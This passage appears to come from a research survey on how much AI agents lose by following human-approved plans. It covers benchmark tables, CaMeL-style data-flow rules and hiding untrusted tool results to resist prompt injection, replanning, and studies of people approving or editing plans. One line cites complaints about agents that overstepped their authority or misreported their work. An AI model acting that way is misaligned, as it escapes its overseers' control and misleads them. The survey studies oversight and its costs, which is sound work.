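| Application | Tasks | Sonnet 5, free | Sonnet 5, planned | Kimi K2.5, free | Kimi K2.5, planned | UI-TARS, free | UI-TARS, planned by GPT-5 |
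|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 46 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| GIMP (images) | 26 | 9 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 35 | 14 | 23 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Impress (slides) | 47 | 27 | 18 | 23 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Writer (documents) | 23 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Several applications | 93 | 34 | 16 | 22 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Operating system | 24 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 15 |
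| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| VLC (video) | 17 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 14 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 361 | 184 | 140 | 152 | 92 | 85 | 133 |

Nearly all of Sonnet's loss comes from spreadsheets and tasks that span several applications. On the other 221 tasks, it solved 115 when acting freely and 110 with the plan. Kimi's losses are more widely spread, and are nearly as large on Chrome and slides as on spreadsheets.

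Spreadsheets are probably hard to plan for because the right action depends on what the sheet contains. A planner that cannot see it does not know which column holds the prices or where the last row is. In VS Code, many commands and settings have the same names on every computer, so a planner can rely on what it learned in training. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved alone in Foerster and colleagues' tests, the planned system solved 11 of 12 in VS Code within five attempts, but only 4 of 13 in Calc.

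Sonnet's gain in GIMP is harder to interpret. When it didn't have to follow a fixed plan, Sonnet solved 9 of the 26 GIMP tasks, while the far smaller UI-TARS solved 17. Something other than ability seems to have lowered Sonnet's score, and the plan may have avoided that problem.

UI-TARS improved because it had GPT-5's help. When Zingrillo and colleagues let UI-TARS write its own plans for a sample of 20 tasks, it solved two, compared with four when it worked freely. Some of its plans did not parse as programs. OpenCUA-32B, another model trained to operate computers, fell from six to one. GPT-5's knowledge of the applications helped more than planning without seeing the screen hurt, but its plans might have helped even more if it had seen the screen. The study did not test GPT-5 working freely on its own, so the 36.8% has no same-model baseline.

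Zingrillo and colleagues report that their system solved 36 of 86 tasks shared with OSWorld, while the earlier system by Foerster and colleagues solved 22. Unequal numbers of attempts probably affect this comparison too. The newer system's total allows five attempts, while the 22 matches the earlier system's total for those applications after three. The newer system could also call named functions.

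### Merging several plans into one

A planner might cover more possibilities by writing several plans in advance and combining them. Zingrillo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five plans for each task, each with a different emphasis. One preferred named functions, another avoided them, and a third followed the usual menus. The fourth checked that the task was feasible before acting, and the fifth verified progress after every step. In a final call, GPT-5 merged the five plans into one branching program without seeing the screen.

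With UI-TARS reading the screen, the merged plans raised first-attempt successes from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks. They kept all 78 original successes and added 27 of the 55 tasks that ordinary plans had solved only on a later attempt. The other 28 still needed separate attempts. One likely reason is that a separate attempt starts from a clean desktop, while a merged program has to continue from the state its failed route left behind.

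Merging roughly doubled the number of tokens spent on planning, from 73,000 to 150,000 per task, and raised the cost from $0.33 to $0.59. For an approver, merging has a clear advantage over repeated attempts, because there is only one program to approve and nobody has to work out afterwards which of five runs succeeded. But the merged program is longer and contains several ways of doing the task.

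### Losses from the plan and losses from data rules

The system by Foerster and colleagues adapts CaMeL, which *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced for agents that call named functions. CaMeL also has the planner write a program before seeing any data. This approach suits AgentDojo tasks better than desktop tasks, because the planner knows what each function does and needs only a few branches. CaMeL adds data-flow rules that restrict which values may go into which calls. For example, a payment function may accept an account number only from a trusted source.

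An approved plan does not need such rules, so an estimate of how much the plan lowers performance should exclude their effect. Foerster and colleagues used none, so the losses they measured cannot come from the rules. Zingrillo and colleagues did use them, but the rules blocked legitimate actions only four times in 138 harmless runs on a separate benchmark. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores of Sonnet and Kimi to the difficulty of anticipating what will be on the screen.

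On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Their agents, all built on GPT-4o, chose one call at a time, so they were not following fixed plans. In two of the designs, the model saw only a placeholder for any tool result from an untrusted source, and could pass that placeholder to later calls. These designs therefore test the loss from not seeing untrusted results, without requiring the model to write the whole plan in advance. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, as a simple average over AgentDojo's four environments.

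| Design | Without data-flow rules | With data-flow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees all results | 84.3 | 41.9 |
| Untrusted results hidden | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Untrusted results hidden, but the model can ask about them | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Hiding the results from the model lowered performance by 37.8 points before any rule applied. Letting the model reveal the hidden text when necessary, or question a second, isolated model that could read it, recovered 14 of those points. Applying the rules then lowered performance by 10.6 points. The rules affected the ordinary agent most, because they forbade many of its later calls once it had read untrusted text.

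Some of the loss from hiding data has causes other than missing information. Costa and colleagues classified only about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right calls depend on the data. In the third design's failures, they found that GPT-4o often mixed up placeholder names or made unnecessary calls, so a model that handled placeholders better would have lost less.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested complete plans on the same benchmark. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote the whole plan in a single call before any tool ran and could not revise it. With the plan alone, the system completed 53.0% of tasks. Adding data-flow rules lowered this by 24 percentage points to 29.0%, mainly because the rules rejected about half of the plans before they started. The 29.0% therefore reflects both the plan and the rules, and the study cannot isolate the plan's effect because it did not test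 an agent working without a fixed plan.

### When each action has a known effect

A click at the same position on the screen might open a product page on one site and submit an order on another. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that this inconsistency is the main obstacle to planning web tasks in advance, and that named operations such as "add this item to the cart" would remove it. They judged that a program fixed in advance could complete every task in WebArena, provided that each website offered a complete set of such operations. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need a model once it was running. The rest would need one only to interpret text, for example to summarise reviews.

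A plan written in advance can use data that its author has never seen. For example, a request to buy the highest-rated headphones under $200 requires fetching the list, filtering by price, sorting by rating and adding the first item to the cart. The author can write those steps without knowing which headphones will be chosen. A request to read an email from one's boss and do whatever it says can't be fully planned in advance, because the steps are in the email. WebArena contains no tasks of that kind, so it is a favorable test for plans written in advance.

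In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the operations by hand for WebArena's websites and tested the idea on 581 tasks. Their system, Baya, writes a complete program before it visits the site. It completed 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% for a ReAct agent with access to both the browser and website functions and 55.1% for one with only the browser. Relative to the ReAct agent with both, Baya has an adherence cost of −11.1 points, but it took almost four times as long per task.

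Chow and colleagues did much of the work beforehand, when they prepared the interface to each site. For example, the shopping site's documentation listed product options as optional, but adding shoes to the cart failed unless the request included a size and color. An agent that isn't bound to a fixed plan can discover this from the error message, but for Baya's planner, Chow and colleagues had to write down such requirements in advance.

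Baya can also fix some of its mistakes. It first tests each program on mock data. If the program then fails on the live site, the planner receives a limited error report without page content and rewrites the code. Baya's advantage over ReAct therefore comes from a plan that can change after a failure, and does not show how well its first programs would have done alone.

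## Letting the plan change during execution

Baya's planner can rewrite its plan, which is a program, after a failure. Other systems revise their plans more often, every few actions or even after every action. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) calls planning static if the plan never changes, reactive if it changes when the executor finds a problem, and proactive if it changes at every step.

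Each revision weakens the control that an approved plan provides, because the approver has not seen the new version. So it matters how much performance replanning recovers and how few revisions that takes.

### What starts a revision, and what it can change

The simplest trigger for replanning is a tool returning an error message or an empty result, which prompts the planner to rewrite the rest of the plan. But some failures produce no error message. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that tried to pick up a pear that was not there. The robot received only a new camera image, and it carried on to the sofa with nothing in its gripper.

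Their system catches such failures by having the model write up to five actions at a time, with the expected result of each. After each action, the system compares the expected result with the actual one. If they don't match, it discards the remaining actions and the model plans again. Actions that only gather information, such as looking around, need no expected result. The system drops any other actions planned after them, because the model wrote those without the new information.

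This trigger scored 3.7 points higher with one model on ALFWorld, and 5.2 points higher with another on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, than replanning only on reported failures. It roughly matched ReAct while using 41% and 30% fewer tokens, respectively, weighted by price. The check cannot detect a wrong overall strategy, and it runs after the action, too late to prevent an irreversible mistake.

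A good trigger for replanning can also make revisions rare. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested agents that work alongside a partner. In one setting, an agent that replanned when its partner's behavior contradicted its predictions made about 2 revisions per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps made 43 revisions and earned 1,490.

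When a revision starts, the planner typically receives the task, recent actions and observations, and a record of any failures. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this material grows during the task, which slows later revisions. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also gives the planner its earlier plans. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The first plan can only tell the executor to identify that person, but once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the revised plan can include the name.

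Letting the planner read new web pages also lets malicious pages influence the revised plan. Baya reduces this risk by leaving page content out of its error reports.

Systems also differ in which steps a revision may change. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, keep the steps already carried out and let the planner rewrite the rest. If pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is step i of the plan after t actions, then

pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = pᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ for i ≤ t

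and the planner can write anything for i > t. This does little to preserve an approved plan, because after one action the planner can replace every step except the first. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, have the model decide whether the original plan can be saved. If it can, the model continues from the last completed subgoal. Otherwise, it writes a new plan from scratch.

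### Full plans revised only on failure

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues tested how much an agent loses if it looks at results only when a tool call fails. In one condition, the model wrote a complete list of tool calls from the question. If a call failed, the model wrote a new plan from the question and all the calls and results so far, including the failure. In the other, the model was a free executor and used the same kind of history at every step. Both conditions had the same tools, the same ten worked examples, and limits of 30 tool calls and eight retries. They ran each configuration three times.

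About two thirds of the 3,044 tasks required looking up facts in a structured database. In one, the agent had to determine whether Google had more employees than Instagram's parent company. This meant looking up Google and Instagram, finding Instagram's parent company and comparing the employee counts. Each of the other tasks combined up to five HotpotQA questions, which the agent answered using a search tool and a reasoning tool.

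The table gives the adherence cost in percentage points (negative where the full plan did better).

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −3.8 |
| GrailQA (database) | 0.1 | −2.3 | 1.7 | −15.4 |
| WebQSP (database) | −2.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| GraphQ (database) | 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 |
| HotpotQA, combined | 3.2 | −1.2 | 9.8 | −2.6 |

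In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the difference was less than 4 points. Both large gains from full plans came from Gemini. Without Gemini, full plans lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points. Otani and colleagues conclude that working step by step has no clear accuracy advantage, but in their regression the advantage was statistically significant for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen on HotpotQA. Qwen's advantage was large, at 9.8 points.

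Questions that needed longer chains of calls or more parallel lookups were harder in both conditions. Working step by step did not generally help more on these questions, even though the agent had more chances to use what it had found.

The free executors used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as full plans did, partly because the model had to read the tool definitions again before every call. The difference was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer output tokens with full plans, but the other three models wrote more. Otani and colleagues write that full plans also reduced output tokens for Gemini, but their table shows the opposite.

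Gemini performed poorly when working step by step, and it also tended to repeat calls. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments more than once.

| Model and questions | Full plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 1.9 | 29.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, HotpotQA | 5.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 6.3 | 39.5 |

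In one HotpotQA task, Gemini had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Working step by step, it searched for his occupations, got an error and ran the same search again. With a full plan, it responded to errors by rewriting the remaining steps, which included switching to the other director in the question and making its searches more specific. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a plan all the way to the answer encourages the model to change its approach.

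GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen repeated calls in fewer than 3% of tasks in either condition. Repetition did not always hurt accuracy much. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini repeated calls far more often when it worked step by step, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower.

Otani and colleagues then changed the database tools so that they no longer corrected slightly wrong field names, and limited the search tool to one document instead of ten. Accuracy usually fell by similar amounts whether models worked step by step or from full plans, but Gemini again did worse step by step. On HotpotQA, its accuracy fell by 19.0 points when it worked step by step and by 6.5 points with full plans.

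These results apply to well-defined questions whose tools only read data. Failures were also easy to detect, because a call counted as failed if it returned no valid result. If a search returns a plausible but wrong answer, an executor following a full plan uses it, whereas a free executor might notice the error. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step work to remain useful for more exploratory tasks. Their main comparison did not include a condition where the plan stayed fixed after a failure, so it does not show how much of the full plans' success depended on replanning.

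### How often to revise

Three studies either varied how often the planner updated the plan or compared a frozen plan with one updated at every step. *Efficient Agents* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, used GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. Lu and colleagues used a trained 8-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, where an agent moves around a grid and handles objects. Erdogan and colleagues used a trained 70-billion-parameter model on WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 WebArena tasks. The table gives their scores in percent.

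| Study | Rare or no updates | Every 2 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Agents* | 53.3 (every 4 steps) | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | 53.3 (every 5 steps) | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Erdogan and colleagues | 43.6 (never) | not tested | 53.9 |

The GAIA scores do not establish which interval is best. The gap between 53.3% and 57.6% is seven questions out of 165, which could easily be noise.

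The BabyAI differences are larger. Updating at every step also shortened the average run from 24.5 steps to 15.8. However, Lu and colleagues had trained the model with updates at every step, so it was never trained to follow an older plan. Their score measures how efficient the route was as well as whether the task was finished.

Erdogan and colleagues saw an even larger gain with an executor they had not trained, from 29.6% to 44.2%. They found that static plans worked poorly when a step depended on page content, such as choosing the most relevant search result. But they had also given the planner that revised its plans extra training on replanning examples and used a different training method for it, so the gains did not come only from letting it change the plan. In the study by Oota and colleagues, DeepSeek had no such training, and revising the plan after each step recovered little of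 the performance it had lost by following a fixed plan on WebArena.

Replanning at every step can also make an agent less consistent. Zambrano and colleagues tested 158 WebArena tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without planning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that replanned at every step solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, while an agent with a static list of steps solved 5.7%. The static list succeeded more reliably on the tasks it could solve, so the success rates per attempt were closer, at about 3.7% with replanning and 3.0% with the static list. A static plan written as a narrative reached about 5.5%. The agents that replanned often got stuck in loops or marked subtasks as finished too early. They also had to plan and act in a single response, while the static system had a separate planner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replanning.

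Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the choice as a trade-off. Let V(c, p) be the reward an agent can expect in context c if it follows plan p. A new plan is worth writing if

E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The left side is the expected improvement from the new plan, which tends to grow as the old plan goes out of date. The right side adds up the cost of generating the new plan, the time it takes and the instability it causes, for example when an agent keeps switching between subgoals.

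Paglieri and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on a graph-search task and on Crafter, a simplified game like Minecraft. In both, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did better than agents that planned at every step or never planned. On the graph task, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often.

Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work well, because it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had to train a smaller model to choose when to plan. That model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model on Crafter while generating 85% fewer tokens. The best interval between plans therefore seems to depend on the model's training as well as the task.

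### Who approves the new plan

None of these replanning studies had a person approve the revisions. An amended plan needs new approval to count as approved, so the performance that replanning recovers comes partly from relaxing the constraint. Some revisions, such as adding the top contributor's name to the GitHub plan, leave the approved steps as they were and should not trouble an approver. Others replace the approach altogether, and the reported success rates do not separate the two kinds.

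Aghzal and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how far revised plans drift from what people would write. They tested GPT-5-nano on 104 live-website tasks and compared its plans with reference plans based on experts' annotations. The model wrote its plans in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each step requires and changes. After one round of replanning, the share of reference steps with a direct match in the model's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL. But the agents completed more subgoals and tasks with the revised plans.

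So the plans worked better as they became less like the human ones. People might still have approved them, since an approver can accept a plan they would not have written. Some of the growing difference may also come from the scoring. A revised plan that continues from the last completed subgoal can leave out the steps already done, which may help explain why the share of missing steps in the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. A language model judged both the matches and the task results.

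The strictest solution is to have a person approve every change. Lu and colleagues' best setting updated the plan after every action, which would require about 15 approvals per BabyAI task. Updating every five steps would reduce this to four or five, but the score was 15 points lower. Replanning only after a surprise would reduce approvals more in some environments than in others. Zhu and colleagues' check found a mismatch on 11 to 13% of actions in ALFWorld, but on 29 to 30% in household tasks with camera images. Waiting for a person would also add to C_latency, which was close to zero in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments because the game paused while the model planned. A system that needs approval for each change should therefore revise its plan less often than one that doesn't.

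A person can also write the revisions. Paglieri and colleagues had someone give their trained agent new instructions during a game of Crafter, such as to fight a skeleton and then collect iron ore. With this help, the agent collected diamonds, which it never managed alone. This demonstrates that people can steer such an agent, but it does not measure how re-approval affects performance.

Another option is to approve limits in advance and let the planner change anything within them. An approver might let an agent reword searches or try another website, but require it to ask before spending money or sending a message. Otani and colleagues' agents worked within such a limit because their tools could only look things up or reason about the results. The agents could therefore change their full plans after a failure without risk to the data. The study didn't compare this limit with wider or narrower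 permissions, so it doesn't show how much the limit reduced performance. Costa and colleagues measured how much their data-flow rules reduced performance, but not for agents revising an approved plan.

The last option is to approve only the high-level steps and leave the actions to the executor. The reference plans in Aghzal and colleagues' study averaged three subgoals, which the agent carried out in about seven actions. A person could approve the three subgoals once, and the agent could change how it reached them without asking again. Otani and colleagues studied revisions at this lower level, where a plan is a list of tool calls, and did not test changes to how a task is divided at the higher level.

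The evidence for approving only high-level steps is the most indirect. The hierarchical plans that did well in Oota and colleagues' study also left the details until later, but nobody had approved them and the workers could depart from them. Erdogan and colleagues' plans also consisted of high-level steps, yet the static plans did worse than the ones that changed. Approving only broad steps may therefore reduce the need for revisions without removing it.

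## When the plan people approve is not the plan that works

An approver who signs off only on broad steps is still choosing one plan over others. If the executor then does badly, it may be because any plan would have held it back, or because the approver passed over a better one. Adherence cost combines these two losses.

### Two parts of the adherence cost

As before, F is the free executor's success rate. Let P_best be the success rate under the most useful plan available, and P_app the success rate under the approved plan. Then

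F − P_app = (F − P_best) + (P_best − P_app)

The first bracket is the loss from following a plan at all, and it is negative when the best plan helps. The second is the loss from the approver's choice of plan. It is never negative, because the approved plan is one of the available plans and so cannot perform better than the best one.

Suppose a free executor solves 50% of a set of tasks, plan A raises this to 58%, and plan B lowers it to 46%. If the approver picks B, the adherence cost is 4 points, which is the choice loss of 12 minus the 8 points that plan A would have gained. A researcher who tested only B would conclude that plans hurt this executor. If the approver picks A with probability q, the choice loss averages 12 × (1 − q) points. That is 6 points for an approver who picks at random and 5.4 for one who picks A 55% of the time.

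*The Default Trap* (2026) reports success rates without a plan and with each of two plans, for nine combinations of model and task type. In one combination, a Gemini model succeeded every time without a plan, 86.1% of the time with plan A and 80.6% with plan B. Approving B would lower the success rate by 19.4 points, of which 13.9 come from following any plan and 5.5 from choosing B over A. But these percentages match 31 and 29 successes in 36 runs, so this choice loss is a difference of only two runs. Assuming that the plan with the higher score is the best one also tends to exaggerate the choice loss when scores are noisy, especially when more plans are compared.

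### Preferred plans and helpful plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which plan will work. They collected 150 math and 150 trivia questions that take several steps to answer, and had language models write two plans for each question. The plans described the steps without giving away any answers.

Each of the 126 participants saw a question with both plans and usually picked the one they expected to help them more. They then received one plan at random, regardless of their choice, and followed it step by step with a calculator or a web search tool. For each of 4,388 attempts, Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. A ReAct agent built on GPT-4o followed the same plans with similar tools.

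A strong participant may succeed even with a poor plan, so the researchers used a model from educational testing that allows for skill:

P(correct) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question under a given plan, γ is how sharply success depends on skill, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model also uses β to predict how long correct answers take. Each question has two plans, and the one with the lower β counts as more helpful. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

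The table shows what percentage of the time each way of choosing picked the more helpful plan. Reward models score responses and are trained mostly on people's preferences. Developers use them to train language models.

| Way of choosing | Helped people, math | Helped people, trivia | Helped the agent, math | Helped the agent, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 52.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 49.0 |
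| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0 | 50.7–53.3 | 38.7–43.3 | 34.7–42.7 |
| Whichever helped the agent | 57.3 | 62.7 | | |

With 150 questions, random guessing would usually score between 42 and 58%, so people's preferences did no better than chance. Participants did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected, so differences in taste do not explain this. Most of the reward models' scores for the agent are too low to be due to chance. An automatic approver built on one of these models would have done better by approving the plan it scored lower.

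Plans that helped people were only somewhat more likely to help the agent. They did so 57.3% of the time in math, which could be chance, and 62.7% of the time in trivia. So a person who tried out a plan before approving it would learn little about how well the agent would do with it. But the participants were choosing plans for themselves, and someone who knew how the agent tends to behave might choose better for it.

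The study provides less evidence about the performance lost by following any plan at all. Both people and the agent did better with a supplied plan than without one, but Balepur and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan, so the agent's score without one was bound to look poor, and the people without a supplied plan had chosen to write their own.

### What misled the judges

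Balepur and colleagues tested whether five simple features of a plan could predict preferences: the number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. These features explained 12 to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37 to 58% in the models', but at most about 5% of the variation in which plans helped. People preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. On trivia, fewer steps did help both people and the agent, but the models favored plans with more steps, which may partly explain why the reward models were so poor at choosing plans that helped the agent.

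In 129 cases, most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one, the question was how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers per game. Most people preferred the plan that worked with season totals and divided at the end. The other plan divided first to get 23 points per game, then subtracted the 14 points from free throws and two-pointers, which left 9 points, or three three-pointers. Participants answered correctly 30% of the time with the popular plan and 100% of the time with the other.

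One trivia question was about Andrew Stanton's notable works. One plan was to find his "major films", and the more popular one was to find his "biggest box office hit". Five people with the more popular plan searched for that phrase, landed on the page for the film *John Carter* and were misled. Accuracy was 67% with that plan and 100% with the "major films" plan. An approver could not have told from the plan alone what the search engine would return.

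Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly, so checking each step for errors would not have caught these plans. This may also help explain Oota and colleagues' finding that a judge's score for a plan barely predicts success.

The study measures how often people chose the less helpful plan, but not the average loss in points. The basketball and film questions are illustrations, and their gaps of 70 and 33 points are probably larger than usual.

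### Editing a plan before it runs

An approver can often edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks with plans that a language model had written in advance. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could check and correct each action during execution, some could do both and some could do neither. The table gives the percentage of runs with a correct result.

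| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Editing only | Supervising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Flight booking | Sound | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

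Editing the plan made a statistically significant difference on two tasks, improving results on the currency task and worsening them on the alarm task. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the program carried out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. The alarm plan was already good, and people who edited it often made it worse. Without supervision during execution, editing it lowered success by 20 points, a loss approvers could have avoided entirely by leaving the plan alone.

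The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the trip failed because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Reviewing the plan could not fix this. Supervising the execution raised success from 6% to 23%, while editing the plan had no effect. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Participants said they trusted most of the plans, good or bad. Between 73 and 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and condition. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan still led to success 78% of the time when nobody intervened. But reviewers can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about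 the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

Tiredness makes this worse. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people repaired plans that could contain errors. Ten of them preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it, but as the sessions went on, participants increasingly accepted plausible results without checking them.

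An approver who knows what is wrong with a plan still has to get it corrected. In a separate test, He, Kim and colleagues took 50 math plans that worked, altered each in five ways and gave a model plain-language instructions for undoing the change. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84.0% of the repaired plans gave the right answer. When it saw and rewrote only the affected part, 54.5% did. For restoring a missing step, the figures were 86.0% and 12.8%. But rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed steps the instructions had not mentioned, so an approver would need to reread all of it.

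Rehearsing a plan can catch problems that would otherwise appear only during execution. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) let people watch a robot's plan in a physics simulation, edit it and watch again before running it on the real robot. The 35 participants felt more in control than with a version that hid the plan, but this does not show that their plans worked better.

### Planning together

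People can help most when they know something the planner does not. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of buying a laptop charger in *Magentic-UI*. The agent may plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. Their system shows the user an editable plan and starts work only after the user accepts it.

To measure the benefit, the researchers replaced the user with a language model and ran 162 tasks from GAIA. The agents, built on GPT-4o, solved 30.3% of the tasks alone and 42.6% when a stronger model simulated the user. They solved 51.9% when the simulated user was another copy of GPT-4o that had a human-written solution plan.

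Better plans cannot explain all of this gain, because the simulated user also answered questions during execution and supplied the final answer when the agents gave none. The user with the solution plan supplied the final answer on 18% of tasks. If most of those answers were right, they account for most of the 21.6-point gain. Mozannar and colleagues did not test a user who only approved or edited the plan.

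Real users often edit plans for reasons that a benchmark does not score. In a separate study, 12 people mostly changed plans to add their own preferences. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 24 spreadsheet users, who each worked once with an agent that planned first and once with an agent that started immediately. The planning agent asked clarifying questions, and 44% of what users told it about their requirements came in answer to those questions. Only ten users changed the first plan it proposed, and only two edited the plan's text directly.

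The finished spreadsheets were similar with or without planning. Planning took longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8), but it led to fewer corrections afterwards, and most users preferred it. The questions probably helped more than the approval step, since most people approved the plan unchanged. A personal budget also has no single right answer, so this study cannot measure how much following an approved plan reduces performance.

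### When a lower score is worth paying

An approver may have good reason to reject the plan with the highest success rate. Suppose plan A succeeds 56% of the time but leaks private data in 2% of runs, while plan B succeeds 50% of the time and never leaks. Choosing B means six fewer successes and two fewer leaks per 100 tasks, which is worthwhile if a leak is more than three times as bad as a failed task.

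To separate this kind of price from a mistake, let P_ok be the success rate under the most useful plan that the approver would accept if they understood its risks. Then

P_best − P_app = (P_best − P_ok) + (P_ok − P_app)

The first bracket is the performance given up for caution, and the second is the performance lost by misjudging the plans. Balepur and colleagues had checked that all their plans were harmless, and participants were trying to pick the more useful one, so their wrong choices were misjudgements. Wrong choices in the alarm task were also misjudgements, since participants earned a bonus for correct results. People knowingly accept a loss only if they have some idea of its size, and these studies suggest that they often don't.

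Some approvals mainly set limits. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves which samples the agent may use, its objective, its method and how many injections it may make. The software then checks every submission against those limits without requiring new approval. More injections might produce a better result, but the person may still want to save the samples. Users also care about how an agent behaves while it works. The complaints collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) include reports of agents that overstepped their authority or misreported what they had done, and a success rate doesn't measure either problem.

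Some evidence suggests that human oversight prevents harm, but it comes from people supervising an agent's actions, not approving its plans. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to manipulate users into choices such as unwanted purchases. When participants supervised an agent, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but they also paid less attention to the parts of the page the agent was not using.

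Users may be able to refuse harmful steps without approving the whole plan. Magentic-UI also has a guard that stops the agent and asks the user before actions that cannot be undone, such as uploading a file. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Participants wanted this check for payments and emails, but several found it unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. This kind of guard lets the agent choose its own route, so it might prevent many of the same harms as plan approval with less loss of performance. Mozannar and colleagues did not compare success rates under the guard alone with those under an approved plan.

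## Dividing a question into subquestions: accuracy lost and gained

A plan can be a list of subquestions for the executor to answer, instead of a list of actions such as clicking or editing files. Overseers might want such a plan because short questions with short answers are easier to check than a long argument. If the executor uses no tools, any loss of accuracy comes from dividing the question, not from pages or screens that the planner could not see.

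### One question answered three ways

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) give the example of whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compare three ways for a model to answer:

- Chain of thought: the model reasons in its own words, in whatever order it likes, and then answers. This is the free executor in the comparison.
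- One-context decomposition: the model writes "When was the band The Shins formed?", answers 1996, asks the same about Paramore, answers 2004 and concludes that the answer is yes. It does all this in one continuous text, so the original question and the earlier answers stay in its context.
- Factored decomposition: a separate call to the model answers each subquestion. The call that dates Paramore contains nothing about The Shins or about a comparison. A final call receives the original question with both dates and gives the answer.

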